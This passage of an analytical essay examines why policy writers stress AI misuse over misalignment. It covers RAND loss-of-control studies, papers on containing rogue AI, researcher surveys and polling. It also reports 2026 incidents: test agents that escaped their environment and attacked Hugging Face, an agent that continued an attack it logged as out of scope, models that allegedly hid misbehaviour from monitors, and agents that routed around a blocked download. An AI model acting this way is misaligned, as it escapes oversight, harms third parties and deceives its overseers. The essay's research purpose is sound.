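Vermeer concluded that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is "imperative". The possible ways he listed to prevent one included alignment research, AI systems that act as guardrails, and the proposal to shut down AI development. He didn't say which he preferred, though he had rejected a shutdown in Scientific American.

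He also described the danger more broadly than before. In the extinction study, the AI system had to aim at extinction and persuade people to help. In the November paper, it needed only goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale, access to important systems, and the ability to survive without human maintenance. He was now planning for an emergency rather than asking whether one was possible, so the change isn't a retraction. The new question is arguably more useful to a government, which would want to stop a rogue system long before it threatened everyone's life.

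RAND's researchers publish under their own names and don't all agree, so it's hard to say whether RAND as a whole has changed its mind. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* quotes a RAND paper that was optimistic about designing "practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. That optimism fits poorly with Vermeer's doubts about stopping a rogue system once it has spread, although protecting a power station may be easier than clearing every infected computer. Loss of control was already a subject there before 2025. In 2024, RAND posted *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a paper from the journal *Science* that names the irreversible loss of human control as one of three kinds of risk.

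RAND has continued to cover other dangers in 2026. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used the same series of exercises for a biological scenario. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, stressed the danger that rival countries with AI-enabled forces could become aggressive. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, reported on exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers. RAND's researchers seem to have added loss of control to their usual subjects without dropping any.

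Funding may have helped. The RAND centre that published Vermeer's November paper accepts gifts from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Longview, all well-known funders of AI safety work. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but donors could still affect which questions its researchers have time to study.

### Control of weapons and control of AI

In security writing, "human control" often means that a person decides when a weapon fires. That kind of control is the main concern of an older book chapter, *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, which covers swarms of autonomous weapons and AI in or around nuclear command systems. Somani and colleagues use the phrase for people's ability to restrain the AI system itself. *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, from the think tank CNAS, uses it the same way.

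Either kind of control can fail without the other. A treaty that required a human to approve every strike would help with the drones that Federspiel and colleagues feared, but not with an agent that copied itself to servers abroad and used no weapons.

The RAND extinction study combines the two meanings of losing control. In it, an AI system first escapes human control and then takes control of missiles or factories away from people. This may be part of why the study suits security analysts, who can treat the AI system as a new kind of enemy trying to acquire familiar weapons and use what they already know about those weapons.

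"Control" has at least one more meaning. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) is about keeping dangerous AI models from spreading, much as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Sytsma argues that in the long run, controlling the models will matter less than controlling whatever people need to do harm with them. A reader who searched security publications for "control" would find all three meanings and could easily overestimate how much analysts write about rogue AI.

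### Six texts on AI that people can't stop

Two other recent papers are about stopping an AI system that has escaped. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. He proposes a framework for containing the system, neutralising the threat and making society more resilient.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the obvious suggestion of turning off a rogue AI's electricity. Colgan is a political scientist who runs a climate and energy laboratory at Brown University. He and his colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the power fast enough. Officials would first have to find the hardware. On-site backup power might then keep it running, as it did at data centres in two recent events when the grid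 connection failed. Without the company's cooperation, the realistic route is through the courts.

The authors think a power cut would be most useful when the system is moderately dangerous and runs on machines that officials can identify. Vermeer had left out local measures like this because he wanted options with global reach, so the two papers complement each other.

Together with four of the RAND texts, these make a small set on AI that people can't easily stop:

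| Text | Danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | An AI system tries to kill everyone | Fewer weapons, limits on gases, pandemic monitoring |
| Somani and colleagues | A general-purpose AI system escapes oversight | Shared definitions, exercises, containment plans |
| Smith and colleagues | AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack | Quick identification of the attacker, a plan made in advance |
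| Vermeer | A rogue AI system spreads around the world | Prevention and joint planning |
| Gruetzemacher | An AI system operates outside anyone's control | Containment and resilience |
| Colgan and colleagues | An AI system escapes the company that deployed it | Court orders, with power cuts as a weak backup |

All six texts are graded *developed*, but this was almost guaranteed because the set includes only texts that analyse an AI system acting against people or outside their control. We can't use the set to estimate how often security analysts write about the subject. None of the six comes from an academic security journal such as *International Security*, *Survival* or *Texas National Security Review*, or from *Foreign Affairs* or the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where the pattern could be quite different.

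The texts aren't independent either. Vermeer wrote or co-wrote three of them. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's November paper, and two of Somani's co-authors, Anjay Friedman and Henry Wu, commented on it. Only Colgan and colleagues have no obvious link to the others, although Colgan's co-author Robert Trager co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

Other policy writers still start with weapons. Chatham House, a British think tank, used AI-enabled biological weapons and autonomous military systems as its examples when it recommended ready-made tools for international AI emergencies. More may write about escaped AI systems after the break-ins of 2026, as *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) already does.

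The six texts show that security analysts can study loss of control with their usual methods: planning for an emergency, running exercises and looking for the point at which a response would fail. These methods work best when there is an incident to respond to, so even these texts say little about the slow transfer of decisions to AI. Colgan and colleagues' approach depends on a moment when officials decide to cut the power, and a gradual loss of control might never include such a moment.

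## Habit, skepticism or strategy: testing the explanations

The RAND team doubted that AI could cause human extinction but studied the question anyway, while De Lima and colleagues never disputed the danger of rogue AI but dropped the subject after two sentences. So what people publish about misalignment depends on more than what they believe. The five possible explanations for leaving misalignment out are disciplinary habit, skepticism, communication strategy, editorial filtering and scope, and each should leave different evidence.

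If habit is the cause, we would expect authors to leave out the dangers that their field's tools don't fit. Biosecurity specialists, who have ways to catch and deter attackers, would write about attackers. New evidence would make little difference, because an accident with an AI system doesn't give anyone new tools.

Skeptics have reasons for their doubts, so we would expect at least some of them to give those reasons in print. We would also expect skeptics to write more about misalignment when the evidence for it improves.

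The strategy explanation is that authors worry about misalignment but think that mentioning it would lose them readers or credibility. If so, they should be more worried in private than their publications suggest. If editors are responsible, the difference should appear between versions of the same text. Authors can post a preprint without an editor's approval, so preprints should be bolder about misalignment than the journal articles that follow.

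Finally, if authors leave out misalignment because their question is narrow, they should leave it out less often when the question is broader. A paper on screening orders for synthetic DNA needn't mention rogue AI, but a paper on the dangers of AI in general probably should.

### How the cases compare with the predictions

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary habit | De Lima and colleagues' table covers only malicious use. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society always survives. | Law professors and RAND's analysts studied loss of control with their usual methods. |
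| Skepticism | Jecker and colleagues gave reasons. Acemoglu gave reasons in 2024 and wrote differently in 2026. | De Lima and colleagues never disputed the danger. RAND's skeptics wrote about it. |
| Communication strategy | Armitage advised doctors to translate AI risks into effects on health. | Armitage explained misalignment at length. |
| Editorial filtering | Seven journals refused Growiec and Prettner's paper without review. Some newspapers dropped AGI from their reports on Federspiel and colleagues. | Acemoglu and Lensman wrote about misuse in their working paper too. A leading journal published Jones on extinction. |
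| Scope | Hanke and colleagues left out misalignment in a paper mostly about models that don't take actions. | More than half of the risk taxonomies leave out AI's own goals. |

Only three of the seven cases play down misalignment: the Brazilian biosecurity paper, the bioethicists' article and the model by Acemoglu and Lensman. The other four develop it. Three texts are very few for testing five explanations, and no explanation fits all three well. Scope and institutions best explain the biosecurity paper, and the bioethicists gave their own reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman gave none, though misuse suited their tools.

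The four cases that develop the idea of misalignment still show that authors can overcome the supposed obstacles. Lawyers applied rules about dynamite and tigers, and Andrew Leigh needed only standard ideas about public goods. Habit probably affects which danger authors think of first, but it doesn't stop them from writing about loss of control.

Habit and scope are hard to separate unless the same people write about both a narrow question and a wide one. The biosecurity specialists come close to doing this. In their 2026 papers, five of them hardly mentioned AI systems acting on their own, but they also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's broader statement, which does mention this. We would expect this pattern if scope mattered.

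Comparing preprints with journal articles yields little evidence of editorial filtering. Acemoglu and Lensman's phrase about misuse appears in both versions of their paper, and Growiec and Prettner wrote about AI takeover in both their March 2025 preprint and the published article. But this comparison would miss most of the filtering that Growiec complained about. A rejected paper has no milder published version to compare, and an author who expects rejection may tone down the preprint too.

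### Why strategy is hard to test

People who hide their beliefs rarely leave a record of doing so. In the clearest documented gap between belief and public text, the text overstated the signer's concern. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May 2023 open letter on extinction from AI, but explained that same week in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the letter to mean that AI deserved about as much effort as pandemics, and hadn't paid enough attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

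This is only one signature, but it is a reason to be careful with others, including those on the biosecurity statement and the economists' statement of July 2026.

People also suspect strategy when someone does speak. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took this as either a terrible communication mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Neither accusation is evidence of his motive. If both silence and plain speaking can count as strategy, the explanation is useful only when we have independent evidence of what an author believes, such as private emails or early drafts. We have no such evidence for any of the seven cases.

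The reaction to Hubinger does make the explanation more plausible, because a doctor or economist who saw that reaction might reasonably decide to write about something else.

### What worries AI researchers most

Skepticism is easier to test, because several teams have asked AI researchers what they think about the dangers of AI. These researchers don't have the habits of doctors or economists. If they also mention misuse more often than misalignment, we don't need to appeal to medical training to explain why doctors do.

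A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.

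The gap is smaller than it looks. The UCL team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, which includes honest mistakes, and few respondents said which kind they meant. Worries about AI itself are also spread over several categories. Adding "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to existential risk and alignment gives a total of at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use alone. This count is generous, since the team's example of a worry about advanced AI was "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

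Still, each of the two misuse categories drew far more answers than alignment did. Outsiders are therefore not the only ones who emphasize misuse, and habits learned in medicine or law can explain only the extra emphasis, if any, that outsiders place on it.

### "Not my first worry" and "will not happen"

Karanam answers the question in the title by saying that the survey "suggests not". But a survey about people's greatest worry can't show that they aren't concerned about anything else. The category shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer contained only about 1.4 worries. If every respondent believed that AI might well cause human extinction but wrote only about fraud because it is already happening, the figure for existential risk would be zero.

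Researchers give a different impression when asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. For one version of the question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

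The same survey shows that people can hold these worries alongside more ordinary ones. More than half of the respondents thought six other scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information and authoritarian control of populations. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

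Some AI researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear AI doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the extinction questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously.

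Van Erven's objection matters most here. The version of the extinction question with the 5% median was about "future AI advances" in general, so a respondent who feared that terrorists would design a plague with AI could give the same answer as one who feared a rogue system. Another version, put to different respondents, was specifically about people's inability to control future advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. Many researchers therefore took loss of control seriously. But a narrower danger can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the questions probably affected the answers. The choice of respondents also matters a lot. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk, the median answer was around 50%. The 2023 figures are also out of date, because AI has changed so much since then.

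Critics of the 2023 open letter also distinguished between whether extinction from AI was possible and whether preventing it should be a priority. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as a pandemic or a war already under way. Someone could accept this argument and still expect runaway AI eventually.

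### Field's survey of doubts and familiarity

Severin Field asked about doubt more directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked whether they agreed with statements such as these:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
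| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Doubt was common even among people who build AI, so it could easily explain many omissions by doctors and lawyers. But the first and third figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. An author with those views might leave out misalignment or write a whole paper about it.

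Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two loose groups. Some saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent people might not be able to control. Growiec and Prettner cite this division as one reason experts' estimates of p(doom) vary so widely.

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. One such argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as power and their own survival. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) were also much less likely to think that people could always turn AI off, at 15% compared with 41% of the rest.

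If Field is right, unfamiliarity could matter even more outside AI, where authors have less reason to come across these ideas. De Lima and colleagues, for instance, cited Toby Ord's book through a review. But the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

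Field tested this by giving each expert one of four short texts. Three were warnings, and the fourth was a news story that didn't discuss AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading one short text also gives someone much less knowledge than being familiar with a subject.

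Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field had attended. Even in this sample, some experts worried most about how people would use AI. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to Acemoglu's 2024 argument.

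### The break-ins of 2026

The security incidents of 2026 come close to being a natural experiment, an event that nobody arranged as a test but that lets us compare what happened before and after.

In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models when hundreds of AI agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. It lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations, according to a passage quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

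These were clear cases of misalignment, but the attack on Hugging Face was loss of control only in a limited sense. OpenAI failed to contain its agents for days, but it could presumably have shut them down as soon as it noticed.

If skepticism explains the omissions, writers who doubted that misalignment was a danger should have said more about it after the break-ins. If habit explains them, writers should have described the break-ins in their field's usual terms, as cybercrime, negligence or poor safeguards. Both explanations could apply to the same writer, so we can't fully separate them this way. AI was also improving quickly during those months, which might have changed people's minds anyway. Academic papers often take more than five months to appear, so most of the early reactions come from essays, news reports and court documents.

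### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He accuses the company of breaking the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. He also calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also seeks civil penalties.

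News reports described the events in familiar terms. Johnson's (2026) headline, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, used the language of cybercrime, while The Straits Times wrote in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the agents "went rogue".

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers reject that second description. They dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". They blame OpenAI for testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. From these lines alone, the suit appears to be about a careless company.

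But the lawyers' argument depends on misalignment. They say OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it knew its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. If the models had reliably done only what OpenAI wanted, a badly sealed test environment would have mattered much less. They also write that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and they quote current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

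The complaint therefore covers a company's recklessness, misaligned agents and a failure to contain them, much like the imagined case of the debt collector. It has a grade of *developed* for misalignment, although it ridicules the popular image of the danger.

OpenAI was the side that used the vocabulary of AI safety. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had worked to address "misaligned model activity", and complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Each side's wording suits its interests. "Misalignment" makes the attack sound like a scientific problem shared by the whole industry, while "foreseeable" makes it sound like one company's choice. This looks more like communication strategy than anything in the seven cases does, but the two sides were arguing about blame, and both mentioned the danger.

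Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. The trade site PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's claims include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

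Five months later, California used two of the same legal theories, deception and public nuisance, in a case about loss of control. Its lawyers needed only an incident to sue over, not new legal tools, which counts against a strong version of the habit explanation. The case is still consistent with a weaker version, because they described a new kind of event as a breach of old duties. The comparison is loose, since the two states' attorneys general may have different priorities.

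### Schneier's genies

The break-ins were cyberattacks, so security writers didn't have to recast them. Whether these writers also discussed the agents' goals is a more interesting question.

Schneier did, and he had written about AI systems that hack on their own since 2021. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) calls this "potentially the most destabilizing" kind of AI hacking. By a hack he means anything that a system's rules allow but its designers neither expected nor wanted, so a tax loophole counts. He gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI system told to maximise an engine's performance and pass the tests might come up with the same trick without the company knowing. Schneier is describing specification gaming, as in the boat race, in security terms.

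Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare AI agents to genies that grant wishes exactly as worded. Besides the OpenAI attack, they mention an agent that deleted a company's database and its backups, and another that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's places. They want to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant, and they call this measure the "genie coefficient".

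Schneier prefers "genie behavior" to "going rogue" because he thinks the second phrase shifts responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, often the AI companies. California's lawyers raised a similar objection several weeks later.

The comparison with genies doesn't fit every case. A genie causes trouble because nobody can list every exception to a wish. But one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in its log that the attack was outside the intended scope, and carried on. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models try to hide their misbehaviour from monitors. Clearer instructions may not help much if a system knows what people want and does something else.

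Even after the break-ins, Schneier didn't consistently rank misalignment first. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he wrote in September that he was "much more worried about human hackers" using AI than about AI acting autonomously. In the essay on hacking, adapted from an August talk and published in November, he called an AI system that hacks by itself worse than one that follows a person's orders, because people might never find out. He may have had different harms in mind in the two pieces, since the essay covers tax codes and financial rules as well as computers. Someone who read only the September ranking might have taken him for a skeptic, although he had been describing misaligned systems for years.

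### Economists and doctors after the break-ins

Acemoglu's writing changed more than Schneier's. He turned from misuse in 2024 to misalignment after the break-ins, as the skepticism explanation predicts, although his growing respect for AI's abilities may also have contributed.

But he still wrote like an economist, about incentives and whose interests AI serves. He seems to have taken up misalignment because of the new evidence, while asking the same questions as before.

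Medicine is missing from this comparison, but medical writers have a relevant case to discuss. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents were looking up government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the website of a national health statistics agency blocked the download, the agents looked for weaknesses in the site and later got the file by another route. The research firm Transluce, whose report Schneier quotes, found that the file was public and that the agents exposed no private data. California's lawyers write of attacks on foreign government databases that store "sensitive health information". If they mean this incident, their description makes it sound worse than Transluce's account does.

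The same behaviour would be much more serious in a hospital, where an agent that couldn't open one patient's record might look for a way around the restriction. A medical journal could describe that as an AI system pursuing its task in a way nobody wanted, but the habit explanation predicts that most authors would call it a cyberattack or a breach of privacy, even if they had read about the break-ins.

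## What the choice of threat model means for coalitions

Doctors who fear poisoners and researchers who fear runaway AI agents can support many of the same laws, even if neither group believes the other's warnings. The table shows whether each of eight measures that campaigners or researchers have proposed would be worth having if only misuse, or only misalignment, were a real danger. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

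| Measure | What it does about misuse | What it does about misalignment | Danger that would justify it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Stops a terrorist buying a pathogen's genes | Stops an AI agent buying them, a rarer worry | Misuse |
| Incident reporting | Reveals crimes committed with AI | Reveals agents that broke their limits | Either |
| Liability for developers | Makes it costly to ignore attackers | Makes it costly to release unreliable systems | Either |
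| Security for model weights | Keeps out thieves | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself | Either |
| Testing before release | Checks for help with weapons or hacking | Checks for deception or resistance to shutdown | Either |
| Limits on open release | Keeps models from people who would remove the safeguards | Keeps models where someone can withdraw them, but hinders outside research | Misuse, and perhaps misalignment |
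| Alignment research | Little, and it may help attackers | Tackles the cause | Misalignment |
| A halt to superintelligence | Stops its owners from seizing power | Stops people from losing control of it | Misalignment, or fear of the owners |

Either misuse or misalignment alone would justify four of the eight measures. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reach a similar conclusion about liability and risk assessments by outsiders before release. They extend it to rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are, and to anything that slows the race between companies or countries. People disagree about how well such measures would work, but reducing one danger this way gives no clear reason to expect the other to increase.

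Allies can still agree on the name of a measure and want different things from it. A biosecurity specialist wants testers to check whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, while an alignment researcher wants them to check whether it behaves differently when it seems that nobody is watching. A law that required tests only for dangerous uses would satisfy only the biosecurity specialist. Similarly, a company that protects its model weights from thieves will watch for people trying to break in, but a model that tried to copy itself would already be inside the company's systems.

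People who worry about misuse can disagree about limits on open release, which lets anyone download a model's weights. Someone who fears terrorists wants few copies in circulation, while someone who fears a tyrannical government, or Acemoglu's Corporation X, may want many so that nobody has a monopoly. Alignment researchers have mixed feelings too, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but researchers outside the big companies need such models for their experiments.

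The two groups part most clearly over alignment research and a halt to superintelligence.

### How alignment can help malicious users

Someone who fears only misuse might even think alignment research does harm. Suppose a terrorist asks an AI agent to spend six months preparing an attack on a city's water supply. The plan will probably fail if the agent keeps pursuing its own goals instead, but it may succeed if alignment researchers have made agents that reliably do what their users want.

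Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this argument for AGI. A misaligned AGI might seek power for its own ends. An AGI aligned with a particular group wouldn't, but members of the group could use it to dominate everyone else. This would require the AGI to be at least partly aligned with them, since nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that won't follow it.

The authors don't think this is a strict dilemma. Developers could try to align an AGI with everyone's interests instead of its owner's, so that it would refuse to help one person subjugate the rest. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some level of it may prevent a takeover without making the AGI perfectly obedient to a dictator.

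That is hard to achieve with current methods. Developers commonly use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to a criminal, and users keep finding ways around the harmlessness training. Anyone who controls the weights can use the same kind of training to give the model harmful goals. Even openness to correction has this drawback, because a system that lets people change its goals may let the wrong people do so.

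This argument has limits. Companies would try to make their models helpful anyway, because customers pay for it, so safety researchers are responsible for only part of the extra risk. Training a model to refuse a poisoner's request also aligns it, but with the developer's wishes rather than the user's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and accept that alignment techniques may still be worth using. They think researchers could reduce the conflict by making models harder to trick and by finding ways to restrict and supervise systems that may be misaligned.

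Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely each danger was to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme would halve the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 4%. Two people could agree on these effects and still disagree about the programme. Someone who put the takeover risk at 4% would see the total risk fall from about 7% to 6% and support the programme. Someone who put it at 1% would see the total rise from about 4% to 4.5% and oppose it.

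Alignment writers have often neglected misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung complain that almost nobody appreciates that alignment can make misuse easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* complains more broadly that discussion of existential risk from AI has largely focused on alignment. It argues that people could still cause a permanent catastrophe with aligned AI by using it to build weapons or deploying it recklessly. In the MIT database, leaving out misuse was less common than leaving out misalignment, but Growiec and Prettner set misuse aside, as did Salib and Goldstein. Alignment researchers who want biosecurity specialists to take loss of control seriously would have a better case if they also took biological weapons seriously.

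### What polls and message tests have found

It might seem obvious that misuse is easier to sell to the public. The evidence is mixed, and much depends on how researchers ask.

Loss of control does badly when people have to rank their worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to misuse, did moderately well, and existential risk came last.

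This method only compares messages with each other, so people may have found the losing messages persuasive too. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a poorly worded message about extinction could have done the same for its theme. Even with these limits, the test supports leading with everyday harms more than leading with misuse, because the two winning themes were not mainly about malicious users.

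The website Clearer Thinking found a similar order. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 403 Americans rated 16 worries from 0 to 4, also in October 2025. The top three were forms of misuse: misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Handing over more and more control to AI came seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. But on average, participants were at least somewhat concerned about everything except the suffering of AI systems.

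People who rated one worry highly also tended to rate the others highly, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two worries. People who worry about scams are therefore more likely than others to worry about superintelligence, which should help anyone trying to unite the two groups. Political views didn't predict the overall level of concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues also provide the best evidence so far of deliberate strategy. They believe that AI poses an existential risk but argue that campaigners should mobilise people over jobs and children instead, to create demand for rules that would reduce AI risks in general. Their proposal goes further than Armitage's aim of translating AI risks into medical terms, because the public campaign might hardly mention the danger that motivates it. It shows that some people who fear loss of control recommend leading with something else, though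 not that any of the writers in the seven cases did so.

Loss of control does much better when people can simply agree that it matters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions, which differ in more than the danger they name:

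| What voters considered | Danger named | In favour | Against, or preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of advanced models, with critics' objections | Misuse | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries, with critics' objections | Both | 55% | 26% |
| A statement that Congress should address the risk of losing control, with no objections | Loss of control | 84% | 7% |
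| Required guardrails instead of no regulation | Both | 78% | 8% |
| Required guardrails instead of a temporary ban on more powerful AI | Both | 66% | 21% |

The statement in the third row asserted that the risk was serious and offered no reason to disagree, so its lead over the first row doesn't show that loss of control is 25 points more persuasive than misuse. When voters read objections, support was similar whether the question named only misuse or both dangers, although the policies differed. Wording made a large difference even between questions about misuse. A proposal for mandatory tests, including tests to check that criminals couldn't turn a model into a weapon, got 71%.

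The survey provides no evidence that mentioning loss of control drives voters away, since 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with the statement about it. But none of these studies ran the obvious test of the misuse and misalignment framings, which is to give randomly chosen groups the same policy with different reasons for it.

The research firm Engagious came closest to observing a framing change people's minds. In July and August 2026, it played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first groups supported six safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A message citing warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

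For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering. The summary gives no scores or group sizes, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, for example by openly admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the evidence is weaker than the reported effect suggests. Still, a real incident should persuade people better than a celebrity's opinion, and this one involved misaligned agents rather than a criminal.

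Explanation alone seems to work only on some audiences. In the Clearer Thinking study, half the participants read a longer description of each danger, with examples. Their average concern was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern about extinction, but only a little.

A much larger shift followed the Harvard event on existential risk in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after a talk, a conversation and questions. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone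 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they gave their second answers straight afterwards, so we can't expect the same shift from a television advertisement.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The largest attempt to build a coalition around loss of control began on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific agreement that it would be done "safely and controllably".

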